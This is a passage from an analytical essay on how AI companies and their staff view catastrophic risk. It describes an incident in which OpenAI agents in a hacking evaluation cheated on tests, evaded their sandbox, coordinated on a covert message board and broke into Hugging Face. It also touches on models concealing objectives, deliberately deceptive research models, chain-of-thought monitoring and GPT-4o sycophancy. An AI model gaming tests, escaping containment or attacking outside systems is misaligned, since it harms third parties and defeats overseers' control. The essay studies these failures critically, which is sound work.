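| Google DeepMind | Rarely mentions extreme risks in corporate communications, though its safety framework covers "rogue AI" | Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, wants the world to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change |
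| Meta | Rarely mentions extreme risks | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in 2024 |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Institute lists no signatory from Meta. It also found disagreement within Google, which owns DeepMind. While Hassabis was warning about AI's dangers, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Whose view counts as Google's depends on who its operative members are.

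Anthropic made its most formal statement when it prepared to sell shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported in late September that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus, which became public on 26 October, contains that phrase.

However, Anthropic presented the claim as a concern people had raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", rather than asserting it outright, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. It also attached conditions, which KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes: the danger arises if developers do not build and run advanced systems with enough safeguards,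 and particularly if people misuse the systems or give them a high degree of autonomy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks it played the danger down.

Anthropic was therefore reporting that some of its members and some outsiders were worried, without saying how many or whether the company agreed with them. OpenAI's statement that it "treats" the risks as potentially catastrophic is closer to a position of its own, but the word "treats" expresses acceptance, and a company can treat a risk as potentially catastrophic while thinking it unlikely.

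Risk warnings to investors are weak evidence of belief. American companies have to disclose what could go wrong, and leaving out a risk is usually more dangerous for them than including it. Anthropic warned investors that its models might be or become sentient, without claiming that they are. At about 69,800 words, its warnings are much longer than Meta's 15,600, but less exceptional beside the 50,400 from Quantinuum, a quantum computing firm (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

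The more specific admissions are more revealing. Anthropic wrote that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that it might therefore become less able to measure the models' alignment, meaning how well they do what people intend. A company worried only about lawsuits could have worded this technical judgement about its own product much more vaguely.

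### What employees have said

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a long social media post, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. A writer in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered too little information to support his warning.

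Two senior people who still worked at Anthropic backed much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Hubinger used "we" only for the belief that extinction is possible, and "I" for the probability. A colleague who puts the chance at one in a million could share that belief while rejecting Hubinger's estimate.

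Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and also posted in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, an average of all employees' opinions would understate the concern among those with authority to decide, whose beliefs matter most on Lackey's account. It would also mean that opinions differ a good deal within a company. However, Marks gave no figures, and senior staff may seem more concerned only because they feel safer speaking.

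Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published video interviews with current and former employees of AI developers at frominside.ai. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania.

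These numbers are harder to compare than they look, because people are estimating different things.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |

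Hubinger and Amodei could agree completely, since things can go very badly without everyone dying. Hubinger and Irving might not be far apart either, since a risk of 10 per cent in every decade would come to 41 per cent over fifty years and pass 50 per cent after about 66 years. But two people who both say "10 per cent" may disagree about what would cause the disaster, when it would happen and what would prevent it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside an AI company, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Such an estimate is much less stable than an engineer's failure rate, and the person who gave it might halve or double it after hearing one good argument.

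Some critics think all of this is advertising. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions a long-standing accusation that Anthropic practises "doom marketing", making its products sound frighteningly powerful. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could have valued the company at $2 trillion. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers were right to be suspicious of someone the company pays. The accusation is less convincing against former employees. Coxon gained little commercially by telling the public that a former employer was behaving irresponsibly, and Irving now works for a nonprofit.

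### Who was asked?

We cannot tell from the sincere warnings of a few dozen people what most of their colleagues think. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Safety teams are over-represented, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. By late September Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. The only one of those 12 interviewees who had worked at Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to resign with a public statement or volunteer for a series of warnings.

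By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published that July calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. But signing shows only that someone favours a policy. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent might sign, and so might someone mainly worried about jobs. We also cannot turn 1,300 signatures into a share of the workforce without knowing how many people in each company saw the letter and decided against signing.

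Two surveys reached much wider groups of researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people picked at random from those who had written AI papers posted online. AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, has surveyed researchers several times. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

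| | UCL | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | June and July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Response | 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people | About a tenth of those approached, or 1,489 people |
| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| Answer | 3% named existential risk | Median 10%, mean 18% |

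The same researcher could give both of these seemingly contradictory answers. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about criminals misusing AI, which was the most common concern in the UCL survey, at 11 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, named by another 4 per cent. They criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast, because this treats researchers as having special access to the future. That is a fair objection to relying on the forecasts as predictions, but it matters less here because even a bad forecast is evidence of what the forecaster believes.

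Neither survey describes the staff of an AI developer. In the UCL sample, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, so the academics' answers may not hold for company staff. The answers are also about two years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

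Low response rates are another problem. Suppose a developer asked 1,000 employees whether they thought AI could cause a catastrophe, 100 replied, and 90 of those said yes. The true share in the company could be anything from 9 per cent, if everyone else would have said no, to 99 per cent. A random sample does not help much if nine in ten people do not reply. None of these surveys, letters and interviews gives a representative picture of what any one developer's staff think about catastrophic risk.

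### Does continuing to build show disbelief?

If surveys can't settle what a company believes, its conduct might, but only when we already know what the company wants and what it thinks would happen if it acted differently. This applies to GM's refusal to spend a dollar a car, and also to the argument that AI developers cannot really believe their work has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, because nobody who believed that would go on doing it. Developers have given three main reasons for building something they consider dangerous.

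AI developers expect enormous benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei hopes for advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, but doubts that society is mature enough to handle such power. Someone could believe there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still think a 90 per cent chance of curing most diseases was worth the risk. Many people would find that gamble appalling, especially when those taking it have not asked everyone else, but taking it would show unusual values rather than disbelief in the danger. The expected benefits are a better argument for building AI than for building it quickly. If slower work would make disaster less likely, developers who slowed down would give up only the benefits they would have gained during the delay.

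Anthropic has also long argued that safety researchers have to build advanced models to study them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023, when Hubinger was trying to create a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that deceived its users. The team wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, pointed out that it might disappear, which would mean existing methods already worked. Nobody could have found out without a model capable of deceiving people. This is a good reason to have a powerful model in a laboratory but a weaker reason to sell one to millions of customers, though Anthropic could say that the sales pay for the research.

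The most common reason is competition. Marks mentioned commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would take over. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it stays in the race, 12 per cent if it leaves the race to others, and 2 per cent if everyone slows down together. It would keep building while sincerely calling for a general slowdown. Anthropic has behaved roughly like this. In June 2026 it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company would refuse to slow down alone, although it would admit outside evaluators.

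Irving thinks companies overstate how far this is a pure coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters. The disagreement is about what would happen if one careful company stopped. Its rivals might become more reckless, or they might relax because they had one fewer competitor to beat. In the second case the risk might fall from 10 to 8 per cent, and the company ought to stop. Nobody can observe these numbers, and a company has a strong financial interest in believing that its rivals would become more reckless. Every developer can make the same argument about the others and continue because it believes it is the most responsible, but at most one of them can be right about that.

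A less flattering explanation is also compatible with developers believing in the danger. Shareholders lose everything whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends, so on purely financial grounds a plan with a 10 per cent chance of ending the world is better than one with a 20 per cent chance of bankruptcy. Employees who object may also feel that refusing is pointless, since the company can replace them. A firm could therefore take a risk that everyone in it believed was real and wished it would avoid.

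Investors' behaviour reveals little about whether they believe AI could end the world. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, and the shares ended the day 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Buying the shares doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warning. Someone who expects a 10 per cent chance of the end of the world has no financial reason to avoid the shares, because they pay off in the other 90 per cent of cases and the money would be useless in the remaining 10 per cent. Anthropic's commitment to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power makes sense in the same way, because a business plan only covers futures in which the business can still operate.

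A company's actions are better evidence of what it believes when they set back its business and it would have no reason to take them if it saw no danger. After models at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. OpenAI also said in late September that it had held back its most powerful model. These decisions suggest that both companies take at least some risks seriously enough to accept setbacks. They are much weaker evidence of beliefs about extinction, since a company afraid only of lawsuits and bad publicity might have done the same. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

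It is therefore easier to identify what the companies accept than what they believe. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It is acting on the assumption that it can do this without losing control. Hubinger, who is responsible for research on that problem, wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. The company can accept the assumption while its expert doubts it, just as GM kept certifying used cars while its engineers measured how weak the switches were.

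### Disagreement within companies and between them

Official positions differ clearly between companies, with Anthropic at one end and Meta at the other, but employees' beliefs may not follow the same pattern. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described a difference between their staff that fits the pattern, but this is one person's impression. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same letter in July, as did senior researchers at Meta, whose chief AI scientist had dismissed fears of extinction two years earlier.

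The evidence of disagreement inside companies is patchy but more direct. At Google, the views of Hassabis and Nanda differed from those Pichai expressed in public. By 2025, OpenAI's Altman had come to expect a manageable transition. In September 2026, the company appointed Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment, to its board. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Anthropic's named employees sound the most alike, but nearly all of them work on safety or run the company. We know very little about what its salespeople, recruiters and data centre engineers think. Many may have no firm opinion, since most people have none about where their employer's product will lead in ten years.

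Comparing disagreement within and between companies would require an anonymous survey that put the same precisely worded question to random samples of staff at several developers and got replies from most of them. Even then, a difference between two companies would not show that either had changed its employees' beliefs, because beliefs also affect where people choose to work. People who think the work is intolerably dangerous mostly don't apply, and those who think it is dangerous but worth steering may prefer Anthropic.

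Turnover also affects what a company's staff believe. If a company doubles in size every year, seven in eight of its employees have arrived within the past three years, bringing opinions they formed elsewhere. Departures can shift the average opinion too. If nine members of a team of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the tenth puts it at 60, the average is 10.5 per cent. If the tenth resigns in protest, the average falls to 5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and the work is no safer.

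## What has happened when safety knowledge was split inside an AI developer?

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, but somebody inside an AI company can usually say whether a model has escaped its test environment. In the spring and summer of 2026, different groups of staff at OpenAI each learned part of what the company's models were doing during training and tests. Nobody combined this information until the models had broken into another company's systems.

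### How AI developers divide safety work

A large AI developer divides safety work among at least six kinds of team. Their names and boundaries differ between companies, and one person may do two of these jobs.

| Team | What it is placed to see | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, which studies whether models do what people intend | Patterns of bad behaviour and the reasoning behind them | Whether the company's networks would contain that behaviour |
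| Security, which protects the company's systems | Unusual traffic and misused passwords | Whether a model has learned the behaviour and will repeat it |
| Evaluation, which measures what models can do | Scores, and tasks that no model solves | What a model did on the way to its score |
| Training, which builds the models | Which behaviour earns rewards during training | Where and how other teams will use the model |
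| Product, which prepares releases | How users react | Faults that users enjoy |
| Policy, which writes rules and deals with governments | What the company has promised | Technical events that nobody reports |

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from different functions assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Employees described a less formal arrangement in The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. They said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If they are right, Altman, whose forecasts attract most of the attention, was not the main operative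 member on security questions.

This division works well as long as each problem belongs to one team. A security engineer can spot strange network traffic without knowing how the model that caused it was trained. But if a model learned in training to get round restrictions, and then did so during an evaluation by using a weakness in the company's network, four of the six teams would each see part of the problem.

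### Who knew what before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, and ran them without the safeguards it applies for customers. The test took place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

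The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who at OpenAI | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Apparently nobody | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file, which began an improvised message board |
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
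| 27 June | On-call response staff | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Investigated the failure of an internal service and found that it was seriously compromised |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for incident response | Were not aware of the message board or of what the agents' communication meant |
| 7 July | Evaluation staff | Resumed the hacking tests |
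| 8–13 July | Apparently nobody | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Staff who had heard of the break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 20 July | Incident responders | Connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents |

In early July the responders repaired the service, removed the passwords the agents had been sharing, told the software's maker about the flaw and let testing resume. Those steps are sensible for a software fault, but they are not enough if the model has learned to look for faults, because it will look for another one. The main model behind the break-in had trained while the original message board existed, and its agents built a new board the day after testing resumed. OpenAI later searched its records and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents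 had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced this model. Anyone who looked through the records before July could have found this, but apparently nobody did.

The evaluation's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Someone who knew both that many tasks were impossible and that stuck agents looked for help outside the sandbox could have predicted which runs would cause trouble.

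Even taken together, these facts did not imply that the agents would attack Hugging Face, so OpenAI did not have distributed knowledge of the attack beforehand. But they made another escape likely, which was reason enough to delay the restart. Combining them might also have shortened the investigation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether it was a victim. It took a separate alert two days later, and then a match between the passwords each company had found, to show that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

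The agents were better than the staff at pooling what they knew. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and reached goals that none could have reached alone. The agents had a common objective and one place to post everything, while OpenAI's staff had neither for this problem.

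Most of what outsiders know about the staff comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues, of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour, but their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company published essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so the reasons for the advice of 27 June are unknown. One plausible guess is that signs of hacking looked like the test working as intended, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack things.

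It is also unclear what the on-call staff understood that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes OpenAI to mean that they recognised the message board. If they did, the leaders of the incident response were still unaware of it eight days later. But OpenAI may have been describing the June activity using knowledge it gained later, in which case the on-call staff saw only some odd traffic from a hacking test and made a much more ordinary mistake.

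Sources differ on when OpenAI itself knew that its models were getting onto the internet. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company said it knew in late May. OpenAI's own wording is that "an internal team" observed this. The journalists' wording would be correct under the American collective knowledge doctrine. On Lackey's account, it would be correct only if the team counted as operative members, which it probably didn't, since it apparently had no say in the restart. OpenAI's publications also differ on how far it was at fault. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it concedes that they "should" have.

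### A problem that fitted no category

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. Recognising it could require people from alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned methods on hard tasks. According to Turner, one way organisations waste information is by having no category for it.

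This explanation is believable but a little generous to the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, reports that OpenAI had taken a misaligned internal model, possibly a different one, offline for months while it developed new protections. Some people at OpenAI could evidently recognise a model's misbehaviour as a reason to stop using it, but security responders seem to have had no instruction to call them.

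OpenAI's changes are mainly about supplying that instruction. It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan, which will set out:

- which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents;
- what happens when a monitor or an employee notices such behaviour;
- which teams have to take part in the response;
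- who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

The last item matters most for what happened on 7 July, because when a rule sets out who approves a restart, everyone else knows where to send a reason against it. OpenAI has also changed the burden of proof. When one of the most serious alerts comes in, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and they should pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The burden of proof was similar at Thiokol, where engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe.

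Under the new system, many alerts will come from software that reads a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a fairly weak test, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

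Escalation rules also do nothing until somebody notices a problem, and a meeting of every team cannot reveal a problem that none of them has noticed. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity in August, but Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes researchers who thought the probing went further than the company had described. Two people familiar with another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, told Reuters that OpenAI's employees did not learn that their AI was responsible until an outside group had found the activity.

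By November the company had added checks earlier in the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group will review.

### Warnings that people heard and set aside

Some warnings did reach people with authority. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times, which saw messages, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the workers said that no extra precautions followed. OpenAI's spokesman replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The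 employees were anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the warning was accurate in one important respect, since the monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong.

A clearer example comes from OpenAI's account of a mistake it made a year earlier. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In May it explained that its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

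The measurements deserved less weight than OpenAI gave them, because none of the tests used to decide on the launch was designed to detect sycophancy. Users' approval in the trial may even have been evidence of sycophancy, since people tend to like flattery. Suppose the testers' comments made it 20 per cent likely that the update flattered people too much, and that users would approve of nine in ten flattering updates but only seven in ten ordinary ones. Users' approval should then have raised the probability that the update was too flattering to about 24 per cent. OpenAI instead treated that approval as a reason to set the testers' worry aside. BP's engineers made a similar mistake when they took the return of drilling mud as evidence that their cement was sound.

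Different measures would have prevented the GPT-4o decision and the restart of July 2026. Sending the testers' comments to the decision-makers again would not have changed the GPT-4o decision, because they had already considered those comments.

| Knowledge | Who had it | What happened to it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were communicating and reaching the internet in May | An internal team | It apparently never reached the leaders of the July response | A duty to report it, and a known person to report it to |
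| An ExploitGym run had set off an alert in June | On-call staff | They judged that the run could continue | A rule to pause unless the alert is shown to be false |
| Testing lacked monitoring | Two employees and the executives they emailed | The executives put the schedule first | Someone outside the release schedule with the power to delay tests |
| The GPT-4o update felt wrong | Expert testers and those who decided on the launch | The decision-makers preferred the measurements | Permission for testers' judgement to block a launch |
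| Agents were probing Hugging Face on 13 May | Apparently nobody | An outsider found it in September | Better monitoring |

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch even when metrics looked good. The promise covered how models behave towards users, not in a sandbox, so it might not have helped the two employees.

Knowledge can be easier to discount when nobody has combined it. An executive who hears a general complaint about monitoring, with no example, can put it down to excessive caution. A team with a striking example may not report it if nobody senior seems interested. Whether this happened at OpenAI is unknown, but the executives would have found the complaint and the May observation harder to dismiss if they had received them together.

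OpenAI's leaders don't always discount warnings. In late September, they held back their newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company's researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company had suffered a public scandal, and days earlier it had admitted that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. The researchers were probably no braver than the employees who had sent emails months before, but their concerns were much harder to dismiss.

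### Do AI developers show structural secrecy?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers share four conditions with the organisations behind the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters: pressure to release, false reassurance from past success, weak independent oversight and structural secrecy. Their brief case for structural secrecy is that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and different information, so safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence decisions about releases. They add that testers may record a model's faults without having the authority to change anything. As evidence, they cite researchers who left AI developers and said publicly that their employers put products before safety.

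From this they conclude that safety information fails to reach the people who could act on it, but their premise is only that it may not. The departures they cite don't support the stronger claim. One of the researchers, Jan Leike, was OpenAI's head of alignment and an executive when he resigned in 2024. When somebody that senior says the company preferred "shiny products" to safety, the natural reading is that its leaders heard the argument and were not persuaded. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, made a similar complaint after leaving in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that the company fixes problems only once they emerge and moves too fast to change its thinking. Both complaints are good evidence of pressure to release, but they reveal little about whether safety information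 gets through.

Resignations would be a poor way to detect structural secrecy even if it were everywhere. People usually don't know what information they are missing because of the division of labour, so they have nothing to protest. The team that saw the forbidden internet access in May could easily have assumed that everyone who needed to know already did.

The analogy with older disasters also has limits, which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say that these show how the dynamics work, not how often they end in failure. They also accept that "consistency is not proof", because the same departures and policy changes would fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. Unlike NASA in 1985, AI developers have read about the *Challenger* disaster, and they employ large safety teams. Barkett and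 colleagues answer that knowing about a danger does not remove the structure that produces it, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of structural secrecy than anything they cite for it. They mention the incident only to show that worries about deceptive models are no longer hypothetical. By OpenAI's own account, a team noticed the problem in May, and the leaders handling a related emergency six weeks later didn't know about it, with no sign that anyone was hiding anything. This closely resembles what Vaughan described at NASA. But it is one case at one company, and structural secrecy explains only part of what went wrong, since the executives who answered the employees' emails had received the warning. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems from test environments without the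 companies' knowledge, but it isn't clear from those disclosures whether anyone on their staff had noticed earlier signs.

Barkett and colleagues propose to test their theory by tracking how AI developers revise their safety policies and by comparing the accounts of people who have left. Neither method would reveal much about information that never reached anyone important. It would be more direct to randomly sample a company's safety findings, including those that turned out to be harmless, and record who learned of each one and when. Including the harmless ones would show whether the May observation was an unusual lapse or an example of what normally happens to such reports. This would require an outsider to have access to internal messages. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read transcripts from more than a thousand agents, but they were not there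 to trace what the staff had told one another.

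## Have safety rules and safety cases produced shared belief in older industries?

Shipyards, air forces and oil companies have spent decades on rules, training and documents meant to give their staff the same view of danger. Psychologists have gathered the most direct evidence of whether this works by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety.

### Level and strength of a safety climate

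Safety climate is employees' perception of how highly their organisation prioritises safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980, after surveying workers in 20 Israeli factories. Researchers usually ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree with certain statements, for example that their supervisor would accept a delay to avoid a risk. The average answer is the level of the climate, and the similarity of people's answers is its strength.

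The usual measure of strength is an index that James, Demaree and Wolf published in 1984:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the group's answers, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance expected if everyone answered at random. With five equally likely answers $\sigma^2$ is 2, so an observed variance of 0.5 gives an index of 0.75. The index is 1 when everyone agrees completely and 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones. By convention, researchers often want an index of at least 0.7 before they treat the average as the group's view.

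Three imaginary crews of nine show why both numbers matter.

| Crew | Answers | Level | Variance | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two 3s, five 4s, two 5s | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | two 1s, five 2s, two 3s | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | three 2s, six 5s | 4 | 2.25 | −0.125 |

Members agree with each other equally well in crews A and B, but B's members agree that safety gets little priority. Crews A and C have the same average, so an organisation that looked only at averages couldn't tell them apart. In C, however, a third of the members see things so differently from the rest that the index falls below zero.

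The index also depends on how we assume random answers would be distributed. Many employees avoid the bottom of the scale out of politeness or caution. If random answers would fall evenly on 3, 4 and 5, the expected variance is 0.67, and crew A's index drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

Perfect agreement on such a questionnaire would show only that people agree about the priority of safety, not about how the work will turn out. In January 1986, Thiokol's engineers and Marshall's managers might all have said that safety came first while disagreeing about whether the O-rings would seal. Adding a question about the outcome would only partly solve this. NASA's engineers and managers could all have ticked "very unlikely" for the loss of a shuttle, giving an index of 1 even though their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

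### Does safety climate predict accidents?

In a 2000 study, Zohar compared 53 work groups at a single plant. The groups worked under the same company policies but had different safety climates, and those with poorer climates had more minor injuries over the following five months. Written policy had evidently not given everyone the same view of safety. Zohar argued that the climates differed because workers judge the company's real priorities by what their own supervisor does when safety and speed conflict.

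Meta-analyses support a fairly modest link between safety climate and accidents. Sharon Clarke (2006) found that people in better climates followed safety rules more and volunteered more for safety activities, but that the further link to accidents was weak. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found that a group's climate was more closely associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor they examined. The average correlations in such reviews mostly lie between −0.1 and −0.4. A correlation of −0.25 would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries.

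Some of that link probably exists because injuries affect safety climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. That makes sense, since somebody who has just seen a colleague hurt has good reason to doubt that the employer puts safety first.

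Experiments avoid this problem. In one that Zohar published in 2002, supervisors received weekly feedback on how often their conversations with workers dealt with safety, and their own managers saw the same figures. The supervisors began to talk about safety more. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores rose, while comparison groups changed little. This is decent evidence that managers can change a climate and that the change can prevent injuries. But they did it by changing what supervisors talked about every day, without needing a new policy.

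The rate of minor injuries is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A crew can be very good at preventing falls and crushed fingers without having heard about a failed cement test. In March 2010, five weeks before the blowout, Transocean had outside reviewers survey the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon*. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, the reviewers judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, although 46 per cent of those surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. On the day of the blowout, visiting executives were congratulating the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

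### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is closer to a belief about outcomes, because it is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In principle, it also rightly puts the burden on its authors to show that the system is safe.

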